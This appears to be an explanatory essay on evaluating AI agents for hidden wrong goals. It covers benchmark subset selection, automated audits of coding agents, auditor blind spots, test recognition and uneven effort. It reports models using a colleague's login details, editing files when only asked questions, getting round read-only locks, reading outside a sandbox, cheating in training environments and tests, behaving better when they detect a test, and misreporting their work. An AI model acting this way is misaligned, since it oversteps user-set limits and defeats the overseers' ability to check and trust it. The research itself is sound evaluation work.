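Agents' scores were harder to predict from a subset than their rankings were. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 when the agents ran on unfamiliar supporting software, but R², which measures how well the subset predicted scores, fell from 0.90 to 0.65.

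This rule could hide an error that all agents share. Suppose ten agents take a benchmark and all have the same proxy goal. They all fail the tasks that distinguish this goal from the intended one, so the pass rate is zero and the rule drops those tasks. The ranking stays right because each agent had lost the same points, but the results no longer show the shared failure. The rule would also drop the tasks if eight agents had the proxy goal (a 20% pass rate) or if only two did (80%). It would keep them if three to seven did.

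Ndzomga warns against using the rule for claims about absolute ability and recommends occasional runs of the full benchmark. Ndzomga also suggests changing the subset when the rank correlation falls below 0.75. However, an error shared by every agent wouldn't lower that correlation, so somebody would also have to look at the tasks that every agent fails.

Asgari and colleagues compared ways of choosing tasks for two other purposes, estimating an agent's success rate and finding its failures early. They used published results from ten benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents on each, so they could check what each method would have found without running the agents again. In one method, Claude Sonnet 5 read each coding task in advance and rated five aspects of its difficulty, such as how hard the fault was to locate and how large a change was needed, and the tasks with the highest total ratings were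 chosen.

They also adapted Ndzomga's rule by choosing the tasks where other agents' pass rate was closest to 50%. The table shows typical results for 13 agents when each method picked 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Tasks chosen | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate | Cost of running the tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 points | $45 |
| One category at a time | 29.0 | 1.8 points | $47 |
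| Pass rate closest to 50% | 39.8 | 12.6 points | $63 |
| Hardest, as rated by Claude | 53.0 | 25.8 points | $80 |

The hardest tasks revealed almost twice as many failures as random ones, but treating them as a fair sample would have underestimated the agents' success rate by about 26 percentage points. Selecting tasks by Claude's ratings revealed more failures than random selection on all ten benchmarks. Ratings from GPT-4o mini, a much older model, produced a similar overall pattern.

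Hard tasks take longer to run, so part of the advantage disappears when the limit is money rather than the number of tasks. At these prices, $80 would buy about 178 random tasks, which would reveal about 49 failures. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, Claude's choices revealed 26 failures for $61 and random draws revealed 19 for $37, so random draws cost less per failure. Choosing hard tasks still saves effort if a person has to read every result.

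The rule based on pass rates had the worst average rank for finding failures across the ten benchmarks when compared with random draws and seven methods from software testing. It found more failures than random draws on SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version, but fewer on the other eight benchmarks. This is probably because the typical agent passes most of the tasks in those two benchmarks, so tasks with a 50% pass rate are harder than average there. On SWE-Bench Pro, the typical agent fails 73% of the tasks, so tasks with a 50% pass rate are easier than average. The rule found 64 failures there, while random draws found 89.

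None of these results shows how to find a wrong goal. Asgari and colleagues counted failures of every kind, and most failures on hard tasks may be ordinary mistakes rather than signs of a wrong goal. A CoinRun level with the coin a few steps off the usual route could reveal a wrong goal, but a search for difficult levels might never select it, because the level is easy for an agent whose goal is the coin.

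### An audit in which AI picks the situation

A searcher can also create situations instead of picking them from a benchmark. In an *automated audit*, one AI model leads another into situations that might reveal bad behaviour, and a third judges what happened. Lim and Neo based their audits on 100 real coding sessions from 41 software projects. For each session, a model chose the point where a planned situation would fit most naturally and cut the session there.

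An auditor model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then continued the session by writing the user's messages and the computer's responses. The model under test acted as the coding agent for up to three more exchanges, and the judge scored only that model's actions after the cut. The researchers tried three situations with each of three models, for a total of 900 audits.

| Situation | What counted as going too far | Share of sessions | Highest model |
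|---|---|---:|---|
| A colleague's login details are in a nearby file | Using them | 1–6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The user only asks questions | Creating, changing or deleting files | 6–31% | Kimi K3 |
| A file is read-only | Getting round the lock | 87–94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |

The read-only row shows the version without the explicit rule. A different model did worst in each situation, so an audit that used only one situation would have given a misleading comparison of the models. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the situations, and they don't show how often the models go too far in ordinary use.

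"Finish the job" could be a proxy for "finish the job within the limits the user set". Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the agent meets a limit, so these situations resemble distinguishing tasks. However, the audit measured only what the models did, so it can't show that they had learned the proxy goal.

In some audits of the first situation, the agent never ran a command that would have shown it the colleague's login details, so the revealing moment never came. Lim and Neo think this happened because they had told the auditor to observe rather than push. This is a smaller version of the original problem, because the agent's own behaviour determines whether it faces the test. If only 40 of 100 agents saw the login details and 6 used them, the rate would be 6% among all agents but 15% among those with the opportunity. Evaluators should therefore record how many sessions reached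 the revealing moment.

The judge's verdicts were fairly reliable. A person who reviewed 30 audits without seeing the verdicts could decide 28 of them and agreed with the judge on 25. In the three disagreements, the agent had changed only comments or documents while answering a question, and the judge counted those changes while the reviewer didn't.

### Blind spots of the auditor

Anthropic runs a much broader audit before releasing a model. For Mythos 5.1, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of which people had written. The investigator could write the system's instructions, play the user, simulate tools and restart a conversation. A judge scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The company considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios are included.

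The system card also lists seven possible blind spots. The scenarios and the test computers may not be realistic enough. The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks, teams of agents and impossible tasks, and most of it is in English. It also barely examines how a model behaves after a user has talked it out of its safeguards. A wrong goal that appears only in one of these areas could go undetected through thousands of sessions, even though the model doesn't choose the scenarios.

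Some behaviour is too rare for an audit of this size to catch reliably. An outside partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials, and then found that an earlier model had done the same. If each session had a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing some behaviour, 4,100 sessions would have a 56% chance of revealing it. Reaching a 95% chance would take almost 15,000 sessions. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

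An auditor that is less capable than the system can also miss flaws that the system finds. Anthropic checks its training environments for ways to cheat, but it had used older, weaker models to check some of its computer-use environments. Mythos 5.1 found ways to cheat that those checks had missed. A later review found that about half of these environments rewarded cheating or made it possible. Giving the weaker models more computing time and better instructions helped them find more of the flaws.

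Using several auditors should reduce such gaps, but only if they have different weaknesses. In Lim and Neo's audit, the same model served as auditor and judge, and its developer had also made one of the models under test. In Anthropic's audit, the investigators and the judge were versions of an earlier Claude model. People or models from other developers may think of situations that these models would leave out.

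### When the system recognises the test

A system may behave differently when it detects a test, and assigning the task does not prevent this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with an artificial task that offered an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

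This is a good reason not to announce tests, but leaving them unannounced may not be enough. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across all the artificial tasks, but it also cheated on a real benchmark task with flawed scoring and sometimes misreported what its solutions did. The results, which peralice calls very tentative because the work took only a couple of days, suggest that a good record on obvious traps may not carry over to less obvious ones.

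Starting from real work makes a test harder to recognise. When a judge compared Lim and Neo's audits with other real sessions, it picked the audit as the more realistic one 42% of the time. In the same comparison, it picked the original sessions that the audits continued 43% of the time, and audits that an AI model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. The tested model suggested in writing that it might be in a test in only 5 of the 900 audits, and it never said so outright.

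But a model may recognise a test without writing about it. Anthropic reported that, judging by its internal activity, Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.1, cheema notes, awareness of a test appeared to affect a real choice in 35% of transcripts. Lim and Neo's scan covered only what the models wrote, so it can't rule out silent recognition.

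The most important question is whether recognising a test changes the system's behaviour, which cheema calls *evaluation sensitivity*. Evaluators can measure part of this with the paired design, giving the system the same distinguishing task with and without a clue that it is a test, as in the Fable experiment. If the results differ, recognisable tests probably underestimate the failure rate. If they don't, either recognition has no effect or the system recognised the test in both versions.

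### When an assigned task gets little effort

A system that has to attempt a task can still stop early, skip the difficult part or hand in something that only looks complete. This would look like a lack of skill in a success rate, or might pass as a success if the check is weak. Slama and colleagues found little sign that preferences affect the quality of work, but they didn't study preferences among tasks.

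Evaluators can use paired tasks to detect uneven effort. If the system completes the ordinary version but skips steps in the version where the goals conflict, a general lack of skill or effort can't be the reason. The evaluator then needs to examine the work itself, not just the system's report. In 0.18% of episodes in some of Anthropic's training environments, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6.

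Changing how tasks are chosen cannot fix a check that accepts the wrong result. For example, if readers reward encouragement, a model that flatters a would-be novelist will pass every randomly drawn task, surprise test and paired test, unless someone judges its answers for honesty.

### When deployment gives the choice back

Even a thorough evaluation with assigned tasks only measures how a system performs when it can't choose. Once the system is in use, it may choose again, or a router may choose for it. The system in the 1,000-task example fails 10% of assigned tasks and 1.1% of the tasks it picks. The lower figure holds only while the system can keep declining the same tasks. If its owners use that figure to justify making it accept every task, its failure rate will rise to 10%.

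The owners can keep assigning some tasks at random after release. Suppose 1,000 tasks arrive each day and the system has to respond to a random 1% of them, with refusals allowed only for good reasons. If 10% of all tasks are distinguishing tasks, the ten assigned each day have a 95% chance of including one within 3 days. At a share of 1% this takes 30 days, and at 0.1% it takes 300, by which time the company may have replaced the model. A search can cover the rarest cases sooner.

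The system will do some of the assigned tasks badly. To protect users, another agent can do the same tasks and supply the results that users receive, which adds about 1% to the cost if both agents cost the same. This isn't possible for tasks such as sending a payment, where each attempt has real effects. Evaluators have to simulate those tasks, and the system may recognise the simulation.
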